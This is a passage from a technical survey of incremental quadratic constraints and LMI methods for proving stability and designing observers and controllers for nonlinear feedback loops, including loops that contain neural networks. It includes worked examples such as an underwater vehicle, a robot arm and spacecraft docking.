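These constraints use the fact that φ is the same nondecreasing function at every step. In the growing pattern described earlier, φ receives a difference of 1 and returns 0, and at the next step it receives 0.96 and returns 0.96. If these were values rather than differences, φ would return more for 0.96 than for 1, which no nondecreasing function can do. The constraint excludes this pattern because the sum is −0.96h.

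Differences between two signals can follow this pattern. Suppose one ReLU input is −1.5 and then 0, the other is −0.5 and then 0.96, and the two agree at all other times. Then δv is 1 and then 0.96, while δw is 0 and then 0.96. The sum over the increments is −0.96h, so the incremental version of the constraint is false for every positive h. The LipSDP coupling between neurons is false for the same reason, except that the two values here come from different times rather than different neurons.

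*Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers* (Kulkarni and Safonov, 2002) shows that stability multipliers do not always preserve incremental properties. *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* (2025) warns that using them to make an analysis less conservative may produce invalid certificates.

The two-state loop shows how far the ordinary and incremental properties can differ. The gain bounds in the table come from Heath and colleagues and apply to odd nonlinearities (φ(−v) = −φ(v)). They limit the size of the output of φ relative to the external input. The second column gives the magnitude of 0.25 − 1.92g, the growth factor over two steps when the slopes alternate between 0 and 1.

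| g | Growth over two steps | Trajectories converge for every input and every φ | Bound on the ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | yes | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | no | 4.69 |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | no | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | no | 12.42 |
| 1.0 | 1.67 | no | 31.74 |

Heath and colleagues simulated the loop at g = 0.9 with a dead zone, a function that is zero between −0.2 and 0.2 and has slope 1 elsewhere. The input repeated the five values 1, 0.6, −0.6, −1 and 0. The output never settled into a repeating cycle, and small differences grew by about 1.2% per step on average, doubling about every 58 steps, which indicates chaos. The ordinary gain bound still holds, because chaotic signals can be bounded.

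They also revisit a continuous-time loop that Fromion and Safonov published in 2004. A Zames–Falb multiplier proves that its gain is finite. When φ is a saturation that limits its output to between −1 and 1, the loop has two different periodic responses to the input sin 2t. Only one of them reaches the limits, and the initial state determines which one occurs. When φ is a dead zone instead, some responses repeat only after three periods of the input. The linear part of this loop has a gain factor of 909, but the circle criterion guarantees incremental stability only for factors below 20.77.

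A finite ordinary gain can still limit the effect of noise. Zames argued that a system is insensitive to noise only if it is continuous, meaning that small changes in its inputs cause only small changes in its outputs. Heath and colleagues show that if the input is noise plus a signal of finite total energy, a finite gain ensures that the average power of the output is at most the squared gain times that of the noise. The result extends to signals that settle at a constant value, as long as the multiplier is valid without assuming that φ is odd.

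For periodic inputs, one can use a smaller family of multipliers due to Altshuller. Suppose the input repeats every T steps and the loop has a response that does the same. The nonlinearity acts on a deviation δ from this response as the shifted function φ(vₖ + δ) − φ(vₖ), which also repeats every T steps. A multiplier whose delays are all multiples of T therefore compares this function only with itself, so it remains valid. If the loop passes the resulting test, every other trajectory approaches the periodic response. The two-state loop at g = 0.7 passes for inputs of period 5. But Heath and colleagues prove, in continuous time, that if suitable multipliers exist for every period, the circle criterion also holds, so the constraint without memory is already enough to guarantee this behavior for all periodic inputs.

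### Splitting the inequality for a large network

If φ is a deep network, the LMI has a row for every neuron. The rest of the loop, however, is connected to the network only through its input and output. Wang and colleagues use this to divide the LMI into two. They look for one incremental multiplier M for the network as a whole, such that

- the slope constraints on the individual neurons prove that M is valid for the network;
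- the rest of the loop passes the stability test with any component for which M is valid.

Dividing the LMI provably adds no conservatism, because the original LMI has a solution exactly when such an M exists. The size of the inequality for the rest of the loop does not depend on the network's depth.

The small-gain test is the special case in which M must be a Lipschitz multiplier, with blocks M₁₁ = L²I, M₁₂ = 0 and M₂₂ = −I. The inequality for the network is then the one used in LipSDP. Setting M₁₂ to zero discards the direction of the network's response. The stability proof for the loop xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ − φ(xₖ + b) relies on that direction, through the slope matrix, in which M₁₂ = 1. Making M₁₁ a multiple of the identity also treats all input directions alike, even if the loop is sensitive to only a few of them.

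The inequality for the network is still as large as before, so Wang and colleagues solve it approximately:

1. Choose M₁₁ and run one of the fast Lipschitz routines, such as ECLipsE or LipDiff, to fix the neuron weights in all layers but the last.
2. Eliminate those layers one at a time, as ECLipsE does. Then optimise the last layer's weights, M₁₂, M₂₂ and P together.
3. If this does not prove the desired gain bound, keep the neuron weights, M₁₂ and M₂₂ fixed, improve M₁₁ and start again.

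The sizes of the matrices in the second step depend only on the widths of the last two layers and the size of the rest of the loop. For a network of 5,000 layers with 50 neurons each, the full LMI would have about 250,000 rows. In the paper's scalar example, the larger of the two remaining matrices has 104 rows. However, the procedure can stop without an answer. Wang and colleagues allow ten rounds, and the full LMI may still have a solution if the procedure fails.

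In one test, a spacecraft docks with another. A standard linear controller computes the thrust, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The constraint 0.05²‖δp‖² − ‖δq‖² ≥ 0 describes a deviation of up to 5% between the commanded and actual force in each of the two thrust directions. The incremental gain compares changes in a disturbing force with the resulting changes in position and velocity. The table gives the smallest bound from each type of method. The plants in the other rows are artificial, with one or five states and an uncertain component.

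| Loop | Full LMI | Split LMI, best variant | Small-gain test, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |
| One state, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

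In the docking example, the split method gives 1.48 even with its least accurate Lipschitz routine, below the 1.79 that the small-gain test gives with the most accurate one. How the analysis connects the network to the loop therefore matters more here than how tightly it bounds the network alone. The bounds for 5,000 layers rely on the closed formulas for the weights, because LipDiff ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour.

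The full LMI also gives only an upper bound on the gain, and Wang and colleagues do not compare it with gains measured in simulation. The small gap between 1.15 and 1.23 shows that the approximation loosens the bound only slightly, but it does not show how close either number is to the true gain. The running times they report are similar to those of the small-gain test and cover a check of one candidate gain. Finding the smallest provable gain to within 0.01 takes a series of these checks.

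### Whether the trajectories settle

Trajectories that converge to each other need not converge to a fixed point. Wang and colleagues show this with the system

xₖ₊₁ = (0.5 + βₖ)xₖ + b,

in which βₖ is an uncertain gain that alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. Each step multiplies the difference between two trajectories by 0.7 or 0.6, and the LMI has a solution. For b = 1, however, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. A fixed point x would have to satisfy both x = 0.7x + 1 and x = 0.6x + 1, which is impossible.

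The counterexample depends on a gain that changes over time. If the rule for the next state never changes and depends only on the current state, then x₁, x₂, x₃, … is also a trajectory, the one that starts at x₁. The distance between this trajectory and the original one, which at step k is the distance between xₖ and xₖ₊₁, shrinks by at least a factor r at each step, so the state converges. All other trajectories approach the same limit. Hence, as Gokhale and colleagues note, a strongly contracting system that does not change over time always has a unique equilibrium to which every trajectory converges exponentially.

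For loops that do vary, Wang and colleagues must also assume that at least one trajectory converges when there is no external input. All other trajectories then converge to the same point. An equilibrium at the origin, which earlier analyses of network controllers often assumed, provides such a trajectory.

The trajectories do stay bounded under a milder condition. In the example, |xₖ₊₁| ≤ 0.7|xₖ| + 1, so the state eventually stays within any distance larger than 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33, of the origin. Wang and colleagues extend this argument to networks with any biases, provided that there is no external input and the uncertain component satisfies a stricter form of its constraint, a sum over time steps with geometrically growing weights. Their theorem does not cover the earlier loop xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + 0.5 ReLU(xₖ + 1), whose state grows forever. The difference between two trajectories of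 that loop can keep its full size from one step to the next, which violates the strict inequality that the theorem requires.

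## Designing observers and controllers

A controller often needs the whole state of a system, but sensors usually measure only part of it. An observer estimates the whole state by simulating the system alongside the real one and correcting the simulation whenever its predicted measurements differ from the actual ones. Açıkmeşe and Corless introduced their sets of multipliers to design observers, building on Açıkmeşe's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Stabilization, observation, tracking and disturbance rejection for uncertain/nonlinear and time-varying systems*.

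Incremental constraints suit observer design because the true state and the estimate are two inputs to the same nonlinear function. An ordinary constraint bounds the function's output at each input relative to zero, so when both inputs are large it bounds the difference between the outputs only loosely.

### The observer and its error

Take a system with a known input u and a measurement y:

dx/dt = Ax + Bw + Gu, with v = Cx, w = φ(v) and y = Hx.

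The observer produces an estimate x̂ from

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bŵ + Gu + L(Hx̂ − y), with ŵ = φ(Cx̂ + N(Hx̂ − y)).

The gain L corrects the estimate directly, and the gain N corrects the argument of the nonlinear function. Let δx = x̂ − x be the estimation error and δw = ŵ − w. Subtracting the two equations gives

dδx/dt = (A + LH)δx + Bδw, with δv = (C + NH)δx.

The input u has cancelled, and every valid multiplier M for φ limits the pair (δv, δw), whatever the real system is doing. By the S-procedure, it is enough to find a positive definite P and a rate α > 0 for which

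−2δxᵀP((A + LH)δx + Bδw) − 2αδxᵀPδx − (δv, δw)ᵀM(δv, δw)

is never negative. Then V = δxᵀPδx satisfies dV/dt ≤ −2αV, and the error shrinks like e^(−αt) from any starting point. The system itself does not have to be stable, because the proof concerns only the error.

### Making the inequality linear in the gains

For given gains, this condition is an LMI in P and M, much like the stability condition for a given loop. In a design problem the gains are also unknown, so the condition contains products of unknowns. Açıkmeşe and Corless replace the product PL with a new unknown R, which makes the inequality linear in P, R and M when N and α are fixed. After solving it, they compute L = P⁻¹R.

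Finding N at the same time requires more structure. Suppose M is block-diagonal, with blocks X and −Y, where X is positive definite. The term δvᵀXδv contains NᵀXN, but with S = XN it becomes

δxᵀ(XC + SH)ᵀX⁻¹(XC + SH)δx,

and a Schur complement turns the condition into a larger LMI in P, R, S, X and Y. The gain is then N = X⁻¹S. For other multipliers, a change of variables like the earlier one to v + w and v − w can often produce this form. The designer must choose this change of variables in advance.

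The method also allows measurements that contain w. In that case ŵ can appear on both sides of its own equation, which must then have a unique solution.

### An underwater vehicle

Açıkmeşe and Corless test the method on a vehicle with a propeller. The propeller speed ω and the vehicle speed s obey

dω/dt = −3ω|ω| + u and ds/dt = ω|ω| − 10s|s|.

The sensors measure the propeller's angle θ and the vehicle's position, and the observer must estimate both speeds. The nonlinearity is the function v|v| from earlier, which is monotone but not Lipschitz.

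The propeller's part of the observer is small enough to design by hand. With L = (−8, −17) and N = −4, the errors obey

dδθ/dt = δω − 8δθ, dδω/dt = −17δθ − 3δw, with δv = δω − 4δθ.

For V = δv² + δθ², this gives

dV/dt = −8V − 6δvδw ≤ −8V,

so the error decays at rate 4 at every propeller speed. The rate says little about the first moments, since this V allows the error to grow by a factor of up to 18 before it decays. The correction inside the nonlinearity is essential to the proof. With N = 0, no quadratic V proves any positive rate, because v|v| is flat near zero and provides no damping there.

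For the whole vehicle, Açıkmeşe and Corless report gains for α = 4. In their simulation, the vehicle's speed starts at 5 and its estimate at −10, while the propeller's speed starts at 0 and its estimate at 4. The estimates reach the true values in less than half a second.

However, their matrix inequality has no exact solution for this model. Suppose that the angle and position estimates are correct and the speed estimates are off by δω and δs. If a and b are the slopes of v|v| between the true and estimated speeds, the speed errors change at the rates −3aδω and aδω − 10bδs. Let p, 2q and r be the coefficients of δω², δωδs and δs² in V. Then dV/dt contains

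2aδω((q − 3p)δω + (r − 3q)δs) − 20bδs(qδω + rδs).

At high speeds a and b can each be arbitrarily large, so both parts must be nonpositive. This requires r = 3q and q = 0, so r = 0 and V is not positive definite. The published gains can satisfy the inequality only to within the solver's tolerance.

A two-step proof avoids the problem. The propeller's observer converges on its own, as shown above. If the propeller's speed stays bounded, which it does for any bounded torque, the error in the thrust ω|ω| also decays exponentially. A vehicle observer of the same kind then converges at any rate below 4, although the size of the early error depends on the propeller's speed.

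### Earlier designs as special cases

Observers for Lipschitz nonlinearities use the Lipschitz multiplier. The circle-criterion observers that Murat Arcak and Petar Kokotović first presented in 1999 use the monotone multiplier. Arcak and Kokotović also introduced the idea of placing a correction term inside the nonlinearity.

The choice of multiplier matters even when a function is both monotone and Lipschitz. For the earlier loop dx/dt = −x + aφ(x + b) with a = −5, a copy of the system that uses no measurements is already an observer. The monotone multiplier is enough to prove this, but the Lipschitz multiplier alone is not.

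One-sided Lipschitz functions also have a multiplier, but its block M₂₂ is zero. Suppose that φ acts on the full state and enters the equation directly, so that B = C = I, and set N = 0. The terms in δxᵀδw must then cancel, which forces P to be a multiple of the identity and leaves the designer little freedom. Ahmad and Rehan, in *On observer-based control of one-sided Lipschitz systems*, therefore add a second condition, called quadratic inner-boundedness:

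‖δw‖² ≤ β‖δv‖² + γδvᵀδw.

This is another incremental quadratic constraint, with M₂₂ = −I. It places δw in a ball centred at γδv/2 with a radius proportional to ‖δv‖, which implies a Lipschitz bound. The two conditions together therefore hold only for Lipschitz functions, but they give information about direction that the Lipschitz constant does not. Ahmad, Rehan and Hong, in *Observer-based robust control of one-sided Lipschitz nonlinear systems*, extend the design to systems with uncertain parameters and disturbances.

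Moodi and Farrokhi use general incremental multipliers and the inner correction for fuzzy models, which blend several simpler models.

Other work estimates unknown inputs, such as faults or attacks on sensors, along with the state. Chakrabarty and colleagues add a correction that pushes against the measured error with a fixed strength ρ, but tapers off when the weighted measurement error falls below a threshold η. Their theorem bounds the final error by

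√(μηρ₀/α),

where ρ₀ is a known limit on the disturbance in the state equation and μ depends on P. Reducing η to a quarter halves the bound. The theorem also requires a matrix equation linking P to the measurements, which limits the disturbances it can handle. *L2 Observers for Nonlinear Systems with Unbounded Unknown Inputs* (2019) allows the unknown input itself to be unbounded.

### Control from an estimated state

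Engineers often design a controller as if the whole state were known and then feed it the observer's estimate. For linear systems this is safe, because a controller and an observer that each work on their own also work together. This *separation principle* does not hold in general for nonlinear systems, where even a decaying estimation error can drive the state far away before the error dies out.

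Xu, Açıkmeşe and Corless (2018), in *Observer-Based Controllers for Incrementally Quadratic Nonlinear Systems with Disturbances*, prove a version for systems described by incremental multipliers with φ(0) = 0. The journal version appeared in 2021. Their controller is

u = K₁x̂ + K₂φ(Cx̂).

A single inequality for the whole loop contains products of P with all the gains, so it is not an LMI. Xu and colleagues replace it with one LMI for the observer and another for the controller, each for a fixed decay rate. They then combine the two quadratic functions into one function V with

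dV/dt ≤ −αV + μ‖d‖²,

where d is the disturbance. If ‖d‖ never exceeds 0.1, V eventually falls to about 0.01μ/α or less.

The proof requires the error in the control signal to be at most a fixed multiple of the estimation error. A negative definite block M₂₂ guarantees this, but no multiplier for v|v| has such a block. Xu and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first sets K₂ = 0, which makes the controller's LMI harder to satisfy. The second keeps K₂ but assumes no disturbance and that, for a given estimation error, the error in φ grows at most in proportion to ‖v‖, as it does for v|v|.

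Their example is a robot arm with angle x₁ and speed x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ + u + d, with y = x₁.

Solving the LMIs gives N = −1 and K₂ = 1. With N = −1, the observer evaluates the sine at the measured angle, since x̂₁ − (x̂₁ − x₁) = x₁, so the estimation error obeys a linear equation. The term K₂ sin x̂₁ cancels the sine term in the arm's dynamics, up to the error in the estimate. The example therefore hardly tests the nonlinear part of the method.

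Xu and colleagues also reduce communication by sending new values only when they differ enough from the last ones sent. After the first three seconds of their simulation, the arm's actuator received a new command every 0.37 seconds on average, and the observer received a new measurement every 1.10 seconds. The guaranteed minimum gaps between updates are only about 0.0001 seconds. This method requires φ to be Lipschitz and guarantees only that the state ends up near the equilibrium.

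*Observer-based output feedback control of discrete-time Luré systems with sector-bounded slope-restricted nonlinearities* compares a two-step design, which relies on separation, with a one-step design that finds the observer and controller gains together from sufficient LMI conditions.

### A separation principle from contraction

In April 2026, Gokhale and colleagues proved a separation principle that does not depend on a particular form of nonlinearity. It has four conditions:

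- With perfect knowledge of the state, the controller makes the system contracting, at a rate c₁.
- The controller is Lipschitz in the state, and the system is Lipschitz in its input. Let ℓ be the product of the two constants.
- When the estimate is correct, the observer's equation agrees with the system's.
- For any fixed input and measurement signals, the observer is contracting, at a rate c₂.

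The closed loop then has a single equilibrium, and every trajectory converges to it exponentially.

The proof compares pairs of trajectories twice. By the third condition, the true state also solves the observer's equation, with the same input and measurement signals as the estimate. The fourth condition therefore makes the estimation error E shrink at rate c₂. For the second comparison, the real system is the ideal closed loop plus a disturbance of size at most ℓE. If c₁ and c₂ differ, the distance from the equilibrium at time t is at most

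D₀e^(−c₁t) + ℓE₀(e^(−c₂t) − e^(−c₁t))/(c₁ − c₂),

where D₀ and E₀ are the initial distance and estimation error. For example, let c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and ℓ = 5, and suppose that the system starts at its equilibrium with an estimation error of 1. The wrong estimate can push the state away by at most 0.96, after about 0.55 seconds, before the state returns.

The loop as a whole need not be contracting, because the fourth condition compares only trajectories with the same measurements, and two runs of the loop produce different measurements.

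The result also covers model errors. If the observer uses a slightly wrong parameter, the estimation error settles below a multiple of the parameter error divided by c₂.

### Neural networks as models of the system

Gokhale and colleagues apply the principle to recurrent networks of the form

dx/dt = −x + φ(Wx + Gu), with y = Hx,

where the activation functions have slopes in [0, 1]. Such a network can serve as a model of a physical system, learned from data. State feedback u = Kx changes the weight matrix to W + GK. An observer that applies its correction only inside φ has the weight matrix W + NH. In both cases, the contraction test becomes an LMI in the gain after a change of variables.

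The identity function has slope 1, so it is an allowed activation. The LMIs therefore have a solution only if the linear system obtained by replacing each activation with the identity can be stabilised by feedback and has a converging observer. The original network need not be stable.

A slow integral controller, which adds up the tracking error over time, then brings the output to a constant target. Gokhale and colleagues fitted a network of eight tanh neurons to a standard system of two water tanks, and in simulation its output followed a target that changed in steps. Their LMI for the integral gain assumes that the slopes of all activation functions exceed some positive number. Tanh satisfies this only on a bounded range of inputs, so the LMI does not give a global guarantee in this example.

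### When the input passes through a network

In some learned models, the control input itself enters a neural network, and the network's output multiplies the state. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, consider systems of the form

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Guₖ + D(xₖ ⊗ uₖ) + f(uₖ) + F(uₖ)xₖ,

where f and F are trained networks and xₖ ⊗ uₖ lists all products of a state entry and an input entry.

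These products usually rule out a global guarantee. In the system

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + xₖuₖ,

the input has no effect at x = −1, and the next state is −1.2 whatever the controller does. If |x| ≤ 0.1, however, the input acts with a gain between 0.9 and 1.1. The controller u = −x then multiplies the state by a factor between 0.1 and 0.3 at each step, so the state stays in this region and converges to zero.

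Shah and Cortés follow the same approach in general. They choose a region around the equilibrium and treat the state entries in the products as uncertain gains that stay within it. For the neurons, they use the standard slope constraint with one input of each pair fixed at its equilibrium value. This constraint holds for all inputs. Solving their LMIs gives a controller and an ellipsoid inside the region, and trajectories that start in the ellipsoid never leave it.

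The controller combines the state, the products and the outputs of the neurons. Because these depend on u, it must solve an equation for u at every step, and the LMIs guarantee that the solution is unique. The main theorem assumes slopes that can be negative as well as positive. ReLU's smallest slope is 0, so some rows and columns of the matrix must be removed.

The example has four states and two inputs, with small ReLU networks that approximate eᵘ − 1 and u³/(1 + u²). In the simulation, the new controller performed better than one that ignored the networks. However, the published numbers for the size of the guaranteed region are inconsistent. The region is a ball of radius 0.08, and the ellipsoid is the set where xᵀP⁻¹x ≤ 1. If the ellipsoid lies inside this ball, the trace of P is at most 4 · 0.08² = 0.0256, but the paper reports 0.1959. These numbers would be consistent if 0.08 were the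 square of the radius.

### Where design remains non-convex

Each design relies on replacing a product of unknowns with a new unknown, which is not always possible.

| Product of unknowns | Remedy |
|---|---|
| P and the observer gain L | Solve for R = PL |
| Multiplier and the inner gain N | Solve for S = XN, with the structure of M chosen in advance |
| P and the state-feedback gain K | Solve for P⁻¹ and KP⁻¹ |
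| P and the decay rate α | Fix α and try several values |
| P and the gain in u = Ky | None in general |

For nonlinear functions whose Jacobians lie in a polytope or cone, Açıkmeşe and Corless let the designer choose the change of variables, because it is unclear which one keeps the most multipliers. In one of Xu and colleagues' two designs, the designer must also fix part of the controller's multiplier in advance. A search may therefore fail because of poor choices, even though others would have worked. Xu and colleagues leave open which systems are guaranteed to have a solution.

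The last row of the table concerns *static output feedback*, in which the controller multiplies the current measurement by a constant gain. This is difficult even for linear systems. For example, a loop with three states can have the characteristic polynomial

λ³ + Kλ² + Kλ + 5K − 6.

The closed loop is stable for K between 1.2 and 2 and for K above 3, but unstable at K = 2.5. A search that starts in one stable interval can miss the other. Gokhale and colleagues note that connecting unstable recurrent networks directly leads to the same problem, because their LMI can hold for the whole network only if static output feedback can stabilise each unstable part. With an observer, the controller can use an estimate of the whole state, and separate LMIs determine the observer and controller gains.
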